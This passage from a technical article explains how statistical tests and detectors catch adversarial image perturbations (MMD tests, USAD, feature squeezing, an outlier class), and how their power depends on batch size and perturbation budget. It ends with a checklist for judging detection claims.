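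5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one. Add one to the count and divide by R + 1. The result is the p-value.
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most α, usually 0.05.

If the batch is clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are interchangeable. The original split is then one of R + 1 equally likely splits, and its statistic is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. With R = 100 shuffles and α = 0.05, the test flags the batch only if at most four shuffled statistics equal or exceed the original, so the threshold is the fifth-largest shuffled value.

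```python
def mmd_test(reference, batch, sigma, rounds=1000, alpha=0.05):
    z = torch.cat([reference, batch]).flatten(1)
    n, m = len(reference), len(batch)
    K = torch.exp(-torch.cdist(z, z) ** 2 / (2 * sigma ** 2))
    K.fill_diagonal_(0)                      # ignore self-comparisons

    def mmd2(order):
        a, b = order[:n], order[n:]
        return (K[a][:, a].sum() / (n * (n - 1))
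                + K[b][:, b].sum() / (m * (m - 1))
                - 2 * K[a][:, b].mean())

    observed = mmd2(torch.arange(n + m))
    shuffled = torch.stack([mmd2(torch.randperm(n + m))
                            for _ in range(rounds)])
    p = (1 + (shuffled >= observed).sum().item()) / (rounds + 1)
    return p, p <= alpha
```

The code calculates all the similarities once, and each shuffle only rearranges them. The estimate of MMD² can be slightly negative, which is harmless because the estimates from shuffled data can be negative too.

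Two mistakes in building the sets can invalidate the result. If the reference set contains the originals of the altered images in the batch, the two sets match pair by pair and are more alike than random splits of the pool, so the test rarely flags the batch. The two sets also need the same mix of classes. A batch with twice the usual share of 1s differs from the reference set even if none of its images has been altered.

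### False alarms and power

The shuffling guarantees that a clean batch triggers an alarm with probability at most α, whatever the statistic and however many shuffles the tester runs. A monitor that tests one clean batch an hour at α = 0.05 can produce 1.2 false alarms a day on average. Lowering α to 0.001 cuts that to about one every six weeks, but requires at least 999 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with R shuffles is 1/(R + 1).

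Power is the probability of an alarm when the batch does contain altered inputs. A test with a power of 0.05 at α = 0.05 is worthless, since it raises the alarm equally often on clean data. Unlike the false-alarm rate, power is not guaranteed. It depends on the attack, the statistic and the number of inputs, and is usually estimated by drawing many batches and counting the alarms. Grosse and colleagues ran each test 200 times and called an attack "confidently detected" only if all 200 runs raised the alarm. This standard is strict, since 200 alarms out of 200 imply a power of at least 98.5% (with 95% confidence).

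### Half the budget, four times the batch

MMD is the distance between two averages in the kernel's vector space, and a test has to estimate both from samples. Each input's vector has length 1 under a Gaussian kernel, so an average over n inputs typically misses the true average by up to 1/√n. Two clean samples therefore lie up to about this far apart by chance:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad N = \frac{nm}{n+m}.$$

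N is the effective sample size. For the test to notice a shift, the true MMD has to exceed some multiple c of 1/√N, where c depends on the data, the kernel, α and the desired power. If the MMD grows in proportion to the budget, so that MMD = aε, then

$$N \gtrsim \frac{c^2}{\mathrm{MMD}^2} = \frac{c^2}{a^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

As long as the MMD is proportional to ε, halving ε quadruples the effective sample size the test needs. If 50 altered digits and 50 clean ones were just enough at ε = 0.275, the test would need 200 of each at 0.1375 and 800 of each at 0.069. Zhou and colleagues derive the same quadratic rule for their own statistics, in terms of how far apart the clean and altered distributions are. Applying it to MMD and ε is an inference.

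For JSMA, the perturbation budget is the number of changed pixels instead of ε. With a wide kernel, halving that number doubles the required sample size if the attack changes the same pixels in every image, and quadruples it if the attack spreads its choices evenly over the image. In the second case, the changes partly average out.

The defender can also increase N by enlarging the reference set. This is usually easy because clean data is plentiful, whereas the attacker controls how quickly altered inputs arrive. With 50 inputs in each set, the formula gives an N of 25. With 10,000 reference inputs, a batch of about 25 gives nearly the same N. Enlarging only the batch helps less when the reference set is small, since N can never exceed the size of the reference set.

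### The batches that were large enough in 2017

Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel to the raw features of MNIST, DREBIN's Android apps and the microRNA data. These are the smallest batches they reported as confidently detected, with the budget or the average number of changed features in brackets:

| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on a linear classifier | Attack on a decision tree |
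|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 (ε = 0.275) | 100 (16 features) | 10 (ε = 0.25) | over 500 (1 feature) |
| DREBIN | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 50 (2 features) | 10 (ε = 0.25) | 50 (2 features) |
| MicroRNA | 50 (ε = 0.6) | 10 (3 features) | not tested | 50 (1 feature) |

Every minimum batch size is 10, 50 or 100, so these are probably the sizes tested rather than exact thresholds. Clean batches passed about 95% of the time at every size, as expected at α = 0.05.

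On MNIST, detecting JSMA takes a batch twice as large as detecting FGSM, which fits JSMA's smaller measured distance from benign data. The one-pixel attack went undetected even with 500 images. If 100 images are enough to detect 16 changed pixels, then by the rule above, detecting one changed pixel would take between 1,600 and 25,600, depending on how much the pixel choices overlap. This is only a rough check because the attacks target different models, but it suggests that a larger batch would eventually have worked. The table has only one FGSM budget per dataset, so it can't confirm the 1/ε² rule.

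The attack on a linear classifier is an exception. Its measured MMD on MNIST was a little below FGSM's at 0.275, but ten images were enough to detect it. The MMD averaged over large samples therefore doesn't fully determine how many inputs a test needs.

The FGSM result on DREBIN has little practical interest because the non-binary values reveal even a single altered app. The JSMA result is more informative because 50 apps were enough to detect the shift, even though the attack switched an average of only two features per app. On the microRNA data, where JSMA changed most of the input, ten samples were enough.

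In the hope of reducing these numbers, Grosse and colleagues also ran the test separately for each class. They grouped the altered inputs either by the class of the original input or by the class that the model predicted after the attack:

| Dataset and grouping | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original class | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| MNIST, predicted class | 50 | 100 | over 500 |
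| DREBIN malware, original class | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| DREBIN malware, predicted class | 10 | 50 | over 500 |
| DREBIN harmless apps, original class | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| DREBIN harmless apps, predicted class | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| MicroRNA cancer samples, original class | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MicroRNA cancer samples, predicted class | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MicroRNA control samples, original class | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MicroRNA control samples, predicted class | 10 | 10 | 50 |

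Grouping by original class never needs more inputs than grouping by predicted class. Grosse and colleagues write that the predicted class works better and that the original class fails for decision trees on MNIST, but the figures in the table don't support that.

The difference matters because a defender knows only the predicted class. Grouping by predicted class works no better than testing all inputs together on MNIST, and much worse for decision trees on DREBIN malware. Grouping also makes the defender wait for more inputs, since collecting 50 altered digits in each of ten classes takes about 500 in total if they are spread evenly.

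### A stronger attack escapes the test

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen label. The test did not detect the attack with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification".

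The upper limit on MMD makes this less surprising. In the same paper, the attack's perturbations against undefended networks had an average L2 length of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. With a kernel width of 10, these lengths limit the MMD to 0.205 on MNIST and 0.017 on CIFAR-10. The chance distance between two clean samples can reach 0.14 with 100 images in each and 0.014 with 10,000 in each. On CIFAR-10, the largest possible MMD was therefore about the same as the chance distance, even with every available image. FGSM at ε = 0.275 on MNIST allows an MMD of up to 0.77, so Grosse and colleagues tested a far easier case.

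Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind FastJSMA, replied in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that the earlier work had mishandled three things. They first confirmed the negative result. On CIFAR-10, the standard test with a Gaussian kernel failed against all six attacks they tried, including FGSM.

Their first objection concerned the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats every part of an image alike, so it needs a great many images to pick up a difference confined to particular patterns. They replaced it with

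$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\lambda)\,s(x,y) + \lambda\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels and s is a Gaussian kernel on the features that the classifier computes just before its output. Natural images of one class form a tight cluster in those features, while altered images lie elsewhere. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, keeps some of the pixel comparison, so that the MMD is still zero only when the distributions match.

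The second objection was that nobody had tuned the test for power. Gao and colleagues split the data in two. They use one part to choose the λ and two kernel widths that maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, and they run the test on the other part. The split is needed because tuning and testing on the same inputs would inflate the false-alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues also objected that altered inputs may depend on one another, for instance when an attacker makes several from one photograph. Shuffling assumes independent inputs, so they used a wild bootstrap instead, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that are correlated between neighbouring inputs. As evidence of dependence, they report that a standard score for it rose by about 13% as ε went from 0 to 20/255. But the score is above zero for natural images too, and part of the rise may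 come from the perturbations changing the distances between images, which also affect the score.

Dependence among inputs also can't explain why the test missed the stronger attack, because it causes too many alarms. It matters most to a defender whose clean inputs depend on one another. For example, 50 consecutive frames from one camera contain much less information than 50 separate photographs, and shuffling them together with a varied reference set could trigger an alarm with no attacker present.

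With these changes, the test, SAMMD (semantic-aware MMD), had the highest power of the valid tests compared, at budgets from 6/255 to 20/255 with 500 images per batch. Carlini and Wagner had allowed for significant modifications of this kind, so the two results are compatible. Gao and colleagues also did not test perturbations as small as those that had escaped detection. Their smallest budget, an ε of 6/255, permits an L2 length of 1.3 on CIFAR-10, nearly eight times the 0.169 of the examples that escaped detection.

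### Measuring spread and instability

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues extended the argument to smaller batches and perturbation budgets. Their test, USAD, measures how spread out and how unstable the classifier's features are, because MMD can miss a difference in variance.

For the spread, they use a Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features and compute

$$V = 1 - \text{average similarity between two different inputs in a set}.$$

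V is near 0 for a tight cluster and grows as the inputs spread out. The first statistic is the squared difference between V for the reference set and V for the batch. To measure instability, USAD adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each image 200 times and records how the features vary together in one covariance matrix per image. The second statistic is an MMD between the matrices of the two sets. USAD combines the two statistics, allowing for their correlation on clean data, and finds the threshold by shuffling.

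At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, against a five-step PGD attack, the power for different batch sizes was:

| Test | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| Instability only | 0.486 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Spread only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Spread alone accounts for the perfect score here. However, some of SAMMD's figures vary between experiments. Zhou and colleagues report 0.832 in two places and 0.562 in a third for what appears to be the same setting with 50 queries. Their advantage at ten queries is too large for such variation to explain, but smaller gaps are less reliable.

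FGSM is a better guide to the effect of the budget, because it always uses the full ε. With 50 queries, the power was:

| ε | CIFAR-10, SAMMD | CIFAR-10, USAD | ImageNet, SAMMD | ImageNet, USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.051 | 0.135 |
| 2/255 | 0.226 | 0.842 | 0.075 | 0.312 |
| 3/255 | 0.408 | 0.858 | 0.187 | 0.620 |
| 4/255 | 0.682 | 0.987 | 0.402 | 0.966 |
| 5/255 | 0.899 | 1.000 | 0.727 | 1.000 |
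| 6/255 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| 7/255 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| 8/255 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Power rises with the budget in every column. At 8/255, the conventional budget for CIFAR-10, both tests detect every batch. At 1/255 on ImageNet, SAMMD's power is no higher than the false-alarm rate.

On ImageNet the instability statistic had more power than the spread statistic, at 0.931 compared with 0.516 for a budget of 4/255. These tests also compare worst with steganalysis on ImageNet. SPAM, the method based on neighbouring pixels, detected 94% of individual FGSM images at 2/255, while USAD had a power of 0.312 with 50 images. Unlike USAD, SPAM had been trained on examples of this attack, but the comparison still suggests that the classifier's features lose much of the fine pixel pattern that reveals FGSM.

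A larger budget didn't always make the altered images easier to detect. Against FGSM on a vision transformer, the power of the spread statistic rose from 0.533 at 1/255 to 0.811 at 3/255, then fell to 0.643 at 8/255. Altered inputs can be more or less spread out than clean ones, so a larger perturbation doesn't necessarily increase the difference in spread. The instability statistic and USAD both had a power of 1.000 at every budget.

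Zhou and colleagues tested only examples that had fooled the classifier, which makes the results at small budgets harder to interpret. When ε is 1/255, FGSM succeeds mostly on images the classifier was already unsure about. A batch of such images could differ from benign data even without the perturbation. This might partly explain why USAD already has a power of 0.810 at 1/255 on CIFAR-10 and gains so little up to 3/255. Running the same test on the unaltered originals would show how much of the power comes from selecting the images and how much from the perturbation.

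These experiments also allow a rough check of the 1/ε² rule. By that rule, halving the budget from 4/255 to 2/255 should reduce power as much as cutting the batch from 50 images to about 12. Going by the batch-size table, SAMMD's power with 12 PGD images at 4/255 would be about 0.33, but with 50 images at 2/255 it was 0.200. Halving the budget therefore reduced power more than the rule predicts, and the same comparison for 3/255 gives a similar shortfall. The rule assumes that MMD is proportional to ε, but SAMMD computes MMD partly from features that don't have to change in proportion to ε. A tester who plans a batch size from a result at a larger budget should treat the rule's estimate as a starting point and measure the power at the smaller budget.

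The smallest budget is also close to the perturbation size in the examples that started the dispute, because 1/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 length of 0.217. With 50 images, SAMMD had a power of 0.147 and USAD 0.528 against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with that limit. USAD thus detects perturbations of that size about half the time, which is a clear improvement on 2017 but not yet reliable.

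USAD also detected attacks that change few pixels. Zhou and colleagues used Sparse-PGD, an L0 attack, to change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, and with 50 images USAD's power was 1.000 in every case. They did not test JSMA, so its examples could give a different result. The one-pixel attack on MNIST probably escaped detection more because of the statistic used than because of the number of pixels changed. Changing ten pixels barely moves an image in pixel space, but it has to change the classifier's features a lot to change the label.

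USAD needs access to the classifier's internal features, whereas the pixel test needs only the inputs and can run on inputs to any model. At 4/255, USAD also had a power of 1.000 against examples generated on three other networks. Attacks tuned to fool the classifier while keeping the test statistic low weaken such tests, and one cut USAD's power at 4/255 from 1.000 to 0.818 with ten queries.

### Harmless shifts

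A two-sample test checks whether two distributions are equal, so it can flag clean data, which rarely has exactly the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. At α = 0.05, the instability statistic flagged 7.8% of clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and the spread statistic flagged 9.8%. These results don't violate the test's guarantee on false alarms, because the two sources differ, but a defender would still count them as false alarms.

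Their remedy is to choose the threshold from batches with an acceptable shift rather than from shuffles alone. When they set it so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, the two statistics still detected 99.6% and 99.9% of PGD batches at 4/255. Choosing the threshold this way would probably reduce detection more at 1/255, where the attack's own shift is much smaller. The method also works only for the kinds of harmless shift that the defender included.

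### Altered inputs among benign ones

So far every input in a suspicious batch was altered. An attacker can also send a few altered inputs among ordinary traffic. If a share η of the batch is altered, the batch's average vector moves only η times as far, so its MMD from benign data is η times the MMD of a fully altered batch. Putting this into the earlier rule gives

$$N \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

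Halving both the share of altered queries and the perturbation budget requires an effective sample sixteen times as large. If 50 inputs in each set are enough when every query is altered, the test needs about 5,000 in each set when one query in ten is altered, and about 500,000 when one in a hundred is.

On a small scale, Grosse and colleagues found, as expected, that more benign inputs made detection harder and larger batches made it easier. Mixing several attacks in one batch also weakened the test when one of them, such as the attack on decision trees, was hard to detect alone.

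For batches of 50 at 4/255, Zhou and colleagues report that SAMMD's power fell from 0.828 with no clean images to 0.344 when 40% were clean and 0.052 when 80% were. USAD had a power of 1.000 at 40% but only 0.350 at 80%. The spread statistic alone reached 0.778 at 80%, so adding the instability statistic made the test worse at that level.

They then tried smaller shares and larger batches, using PGD at 8/255. This is USAD's power:

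| Altered share | 50 queries | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

SAMMD's detection rate stayed near the false-alarm rate throughout, even with 1,000 queries of which 100 were altered. This is partly because the reference set always had 100 images, so raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 queries increased N only from 33 to 91. Larger batches would help more with a larger reference set.

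USAD's power depends more on the share of altered inputs than on their number. Its power was 0.650 with 5 altured images in a batch of 50, but 0.396 with 50 in a batch of 1,000. An attacker can lower the share by sending altered inputs more slowly, even without controlling how much ordinary traffic arrives.

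## Detecting single altered inputs at different budgets

A batch test returns one p-value for the whole batch, so the defender can't tell from an alarm which inputs to reject. Shrinking the batch to a single image doesn't help if the test compares pixels. With one query, the effective sample size N is below 1 however large the reference set is, so clean data can differ by an MMD of about 1 by chance. Even FGSM at ε = 0.275 on MNIST can't produce an MMD above 0.77. Grosse and colleagues tried a two-sample test and several simple outlier tests on single inputs, but many of them failed with so many features.

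A single altered input is easier to detect with a measurement that varies little among clean inputs of the same class. In *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019) compared the classifier's softmax output for one input with its outputs for up to 100 clean inputs of the predicted class. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random altered input scores higher than a random clean one (50% is guessing). With energy distance, the AUC for FGSM was 98.7% on MNIST and 75.9% on CIFAR-10.

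Saha and colleagues write that the AUC hardly varied between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, although they publish only averages over the five budgets. This is plausible because the score depends on the classifier's output rather than on how far the pixels moved.

### An extra class for altered inputs

Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier itself to recognise altered inputs. They trained an ordinary network and generated adversarial examples from its training images. Then they trained a second network on the original and altered images, adding an "outlier" class as the correct label for every altered image. Altered images made up a third of each training batch.

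An attack on the second network can end in three ways. The network may assign the image to the outlier class, give it its original label, or give it a wrong label, which is the only outcome that helps the attacker. These are the results on MNIST for networks trained on the same kind of attack, using FGSM at ε = 0.275 or JSMA with up to 200 changed pixels:

| Attack | Examples made on | Flagged | Labelled correctly | Missed |
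|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | the defended network | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | the defended network | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | the defended network | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | a substitute without the extra class | 55.72% | 42.67% | 1.61% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | a substitute with the extra class | 81.64% | 17.64% | 0.72% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | a substitute without the extra class | 97% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

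The defence wrongly flagged about 0.5% of clean digits, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

At ε = 0.1 the network flagged 55.72% of the images, and it still labelled most of the unflagged ones correctly, because a perturbation this small often fails to fool it. Only 1.61% of the images got through with a wrong label. Excluding the correctly labelled images, the network flagged 97% of the rest. A detection rate at a small budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts every attempt or only the successful ones.

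FGSM may also be an unusually easy attack for this defence to detect. The untargeted gradient favours the most likely wrong class, which in the defended network may be the outlier class. The attack would then push inputs into the very class used to flag them. Results from the two substitutes fit this explanation, since the network flagged far more of the examples made on the substitute that also had an outlier class. At ε = 0.275, though, it flagged every example made on the ordinary substitute, so it can detect large FGSM perturbations even when the substitute has no outlier class.

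### Training on one attack and facing another

The outlier class generalises from JSMA to FGSM examples, but not the reverse. After training on JSMA examples alone, the MNIST network flagged 77.16% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, 96.6% at 0.275 and 99.58% at 0.6. After training on FGSM examples alone, it flagged 9.63% of JSMA examples and mislabelled the other 90.37%.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that FGSM examples lie off to one side of the clean data, while JSMA examples lie between the clean classes. Their evidence is that the network trained on JSMA examples put many more of its misclassified clean digits into the outlier class than the network trained on FGSM examples did. A simpler explanation may be that FGSM gives every digit a grey background, which a network can learn to flag on its own, and JSMA does not.

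On DREBIN's Android apps, training with the outlier class gave no better protection against JSMA, but the attack then had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3. On the microRNA data, detection rose and then fell as the FGSM budget grew:

| ε | Logistic regression, flagged | Logistic regression, missed | Neural network, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 64.6% | 5.9% | 10.4% |
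| 0.6 | 64.9% | 32.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 26.3% | 69.2% | 2.0% |
| 1.0 | 6.7% | 87.2% | 0.7% |

Grosse and colleagues attribute this pattern to the limited capacity of logistic regression, and the geometry of a linear model shows how that could happen. Along any straight line, each class in a linear model scores highest on at most one unbroken stretch. FGSM moves a sample along a straight line, and ε sets how far. At ε = 0.2 most samples are still in their own class, at 0.4 most have reached the outlier class, and at 1.0 most have passed through it into the wrong class. A neural network can place outlier regions on both sides of a class, which may be why its misses became rare at large budgets.

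### Re-tests with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the outlier-class defence and confirmed that it detects nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples. When trained on their own attack, it also detected 98.5% of that attack's examples on MNIST. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, which Grosse and colleagues had not tried, flagging 70% of the altered images but also 40% of the clean ones.

They also tested a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a second network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input. On CIFAR-10 it detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train detected 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%. They found the detector very hard to train, so better tuning might improve these results somewhat.

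A false-positive rate of 28% would rule out most practical uses. If one image in a thousand is altered, the detector raises about 280 false alarms for every altered image and misses about a fifth of the altered ones.

How much the detection rate drops from weak to strong attacks varies a lot between detectors. One method disables random units in the network and measures how much the prediction changes. On MNIST it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples but 75% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, while on CIFAR-10 it detected 95% of Carlini and Wagner's examples. These figures all come from attacks that ignored the detector. When the attack took the detector into account, all ten detectors in the study failed, usually with only a small increase in the perturbation. Against the outlier-class detector on MNIST, the average L2 length of a successful perturbation rose only from 2.05 to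 2.26.

### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector that needs no adversarial examples for training. It simplifies the image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two lists of probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \lVert p(x) - p(\text{simplified } x)\rVert_1.$$

The score is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. If simplifying a clean image moves the probabilities from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.85, 0.15), the score is 0.1. If simplifying an altered image moves the probabilities from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.1), the score is 1.4.

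Xu and colleagues simplified images by storing fewer brightness levels, replacing each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window, or averaging similar patches. They took the highest score from several of these methods and set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images exceeded it.

On MNIST, the combined detector caught every successful FGSM and JSMA example. Its threshold there was only 0.0029. Since the score is twice the total probability that moves between classes, a shift of 0.15 percentage points was enough for an alarm. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much more sensitive to simplification even on clean images, which forced the threshold up to 1.14, so 57% of the probability had to move. The results also varied much more between attacks:

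| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average L2 length | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.37 | 55.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | 0.45 | 98.1% |
| FGSM | 0.86 | 20.8% |
| JSMA | 4.95 | 83.7% |

The targeted attacks here aim for the next class in the list. When JSMA aimed for the least likely class, the detector caught 88.5%. Each attack started from only 100 images, and half were reserved for setting the threshold, so the 20.8% is probably ten images out of 48.

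Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM's examples escape detection because their perturbations are larger than those of the more advanced attacks, and their filters are best at undoing small perturbations. If so, a larger budget would make detection harder. But the length of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation. JSMA's perturbations were nearly six times as long as FGSM's, yet the detector caught four times as many of JSMA's examples. Iterative FGSM made shorter perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's attack, yet its examples escaped detection far more often.

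The shape of the perturbation probably matters more. A median filter usually removes an isolated bright pixel, because the median comes from the neighbouring pixels. FGSM alters all four pixels in the window, so the filter can only pick an altered value. After median filtering, the classifier labelled 84% of the JSMA images correctly but only 38% of the FGSM images.

Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that took their MNIST detector into account. It succeeded on 68% of images with no limit on the perturbation, and on 1% when they capped each pixel's change at 0.3. However, they got the 1% figure by trimming perturbations made without a limit, so it doesn't show how well an attack designed for that cap would do.

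### Local smoothness and edges

Some detectors look directly for the disturbance that FGSM leaves between neighbouring pixels. One, based on natural scene statistics, subtracts the local average from each pixel, divides by the local contrast, and summarises the results in 18 numbers. A classifier then learns to use these numbers to distinguish clean images from PGD examples.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) re-tested this detector along with seven others. On MNIST, the detector flagged every FGSM example and no clean digits, but only 0.01% of JSMA examples. Feature squeezing flagged 99.88% of the same JSMA examples.

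Corbino's edge-based detector needs no training at all. It computes one number per image:

$$T = \frac{\text{sum of squared brightness differences between neighbouring pixels}}{\text{sum of squared pixel values}}.$$

The actual numerator uses more accurate slope estimates than simple differences. In a clean photograph, most of the numerator comes from the edges of objects, but FGSM adds to it across the whole image. At ε = 16/255, FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on how the slope was estimated. 20-step PGD raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times, even though the classifier was almost completely confident in its wrong answer. Corbino attributes the difference to FGSM taking the full step on every pixel, while PGD leaves many changes below the limit.

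These figures come from a single photograph of peppers. Corbino proposes setting the alarm threshold from a collection of clean images but reports no false-positive rate. The rate could be high, because a clean photograph of gravel has far more edges than one of the sky.

Inputs altered with smaller budgets would also be much harder for this detector to catch. The extra edge energy is roughly proportional to ε² if the sign pattern is unrelated to the edges in the picture. Scaling down Corbino's lowest FGSM figure this way gives a T of about 1.8 times the clean value at 8/255, 1.2 times at 4/255 and 1.05 times at 2/255. T surely varies by more than 20% among ordinary photographs.

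### The same detectors at three budgets

The re-tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues show how differently detectors respond to FGSM's budget. These are detection rates for successful attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Detector | FGSM, 8/255 | FGSM, 16/255 | FGSM, 32/255 | JSMA | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | 87.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.1% | 6.6% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 53.0% | 81.2% | 94.2% | 82.3% | 0.1–3.8% |
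| MagNet | 0.7% | 3.1% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 29.3% | 35.3% | 32.8% | 78.2% | 5.1% |
| Density and uncertainty | 35.0% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 59.0% | 0.04–7.3% |

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes the distribution of distances from an input to its nearest neighbours. MagNet reconstructs the image with a network trained on clean data and flags the input if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The last detector combines an estimate of how common the classifier's activations are with the random-unit method that Carlini and Wagner tested.

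Only the first three detectors do much better at 32/255 than at 8/255. MagNet's detection rate rises from almost zero at 16/255 to 100% at 32/255, so a test at 32/255 alone would not reveal how poorly it performs at 16/255. Feature squeezing's detection rate barely changes with the budget, and its low FGSM rates and high JSMA rate agree with the original results.

At 32/255, in the last row, the detector flagged only 0.08% of altered images and 0.04% of clean ones. Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained it for each attack, and in this case the training probably set a useless threshold. The underlying measurements might still separate altered images from clean ones.

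### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a short proof that can be used to judge claims about a detector's robustness without running any attack. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the clean image with the right label and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr shows that such a detector could be used to build a classifier that never rejects an input and labels the image correctly at distance ε/2.

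Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x to x′, at most ε/2 away. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it returns a label, use that label. It must be right, because x′ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that input's label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must reject it or label it correctly, and since the detector didn't reject it, the label is correct. The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

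The search could take impossibly long for a deep network, so the result is useful as a plausibility check rather than as a way to build a practical classifier. The proof works for any distance metric, including the number of changed features, so a detector robust to 80 changed pixels would imply that a classifier robust to 40 exists.

To apply the check, Tramèr subtracts the detector's false-positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. The result is a lower limit on the robust accuracy that the detector's published figures imply. One CIFAR-10 detector's figures implied at least 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9, but the best classifier available reached only 30% at 1.45. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than any then known. They included feature squeezing on ImageNet (67% implied, against 54% for the best known classifier) and the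 outlier class on MNIST (98% against 94%).

Such a gap doesn't prove the claim false, because a slow classifier might in principle be far more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this, since robustness so far seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing time. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and the best guaranteed detector 37% at 8/255.

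The natural-scene-statistics detector fails this check badly. At 16/255, it missed 0.06% of FGSM examples and flagged 6.56% of clean images. A CIFAR-10 classifier in the same study had a 6.65% error rate. If the detector did as well against every attack, these figures would imply a classifier with about 87% accuracy at 8/255, but the best one in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at the smaller budget of 4/255.

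The high score is possible because FGSM always uses the whole budget, while an attacker can use less. The same detector caught 93% of PGD examples at 16/255 but only 57% at 8/255. When the attacker can choose the perturbation size, a detector's worst-case performance cannot improve as the budget grows, even if it detects a larger share of full-size FGSM steps.

### A checklist for detection claims

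- Attack: Find out which attacks the detector faced and whether it trained on the same ones. Look for results on both FGSM and JSMA, on a stronger attack, and on an attack that takes the detector into account. Check whether the detection rate counts all attempts or only those that fooled the classifier.
- Budget: Note the measure and the scale, and look for results at several budgets, including small ones. For a claim about every perturbation up to ε, use the lowest detection rate at any budget up to ε. Then compare the implied accuracy with the best current classifier at ε/2.
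- False-positive rate: Look for a rate measured on clean inputs that played no part in setting the threshold, and multiply it by the number of clean inputs expected per day. An AUC alone doesn't give this rate.
- Dataset: Treat a result on MNIST as a result about MNIST, where black borders alone can give an attack away. For a detector meant for photographs, ask for results on photographs of the size it will receive.
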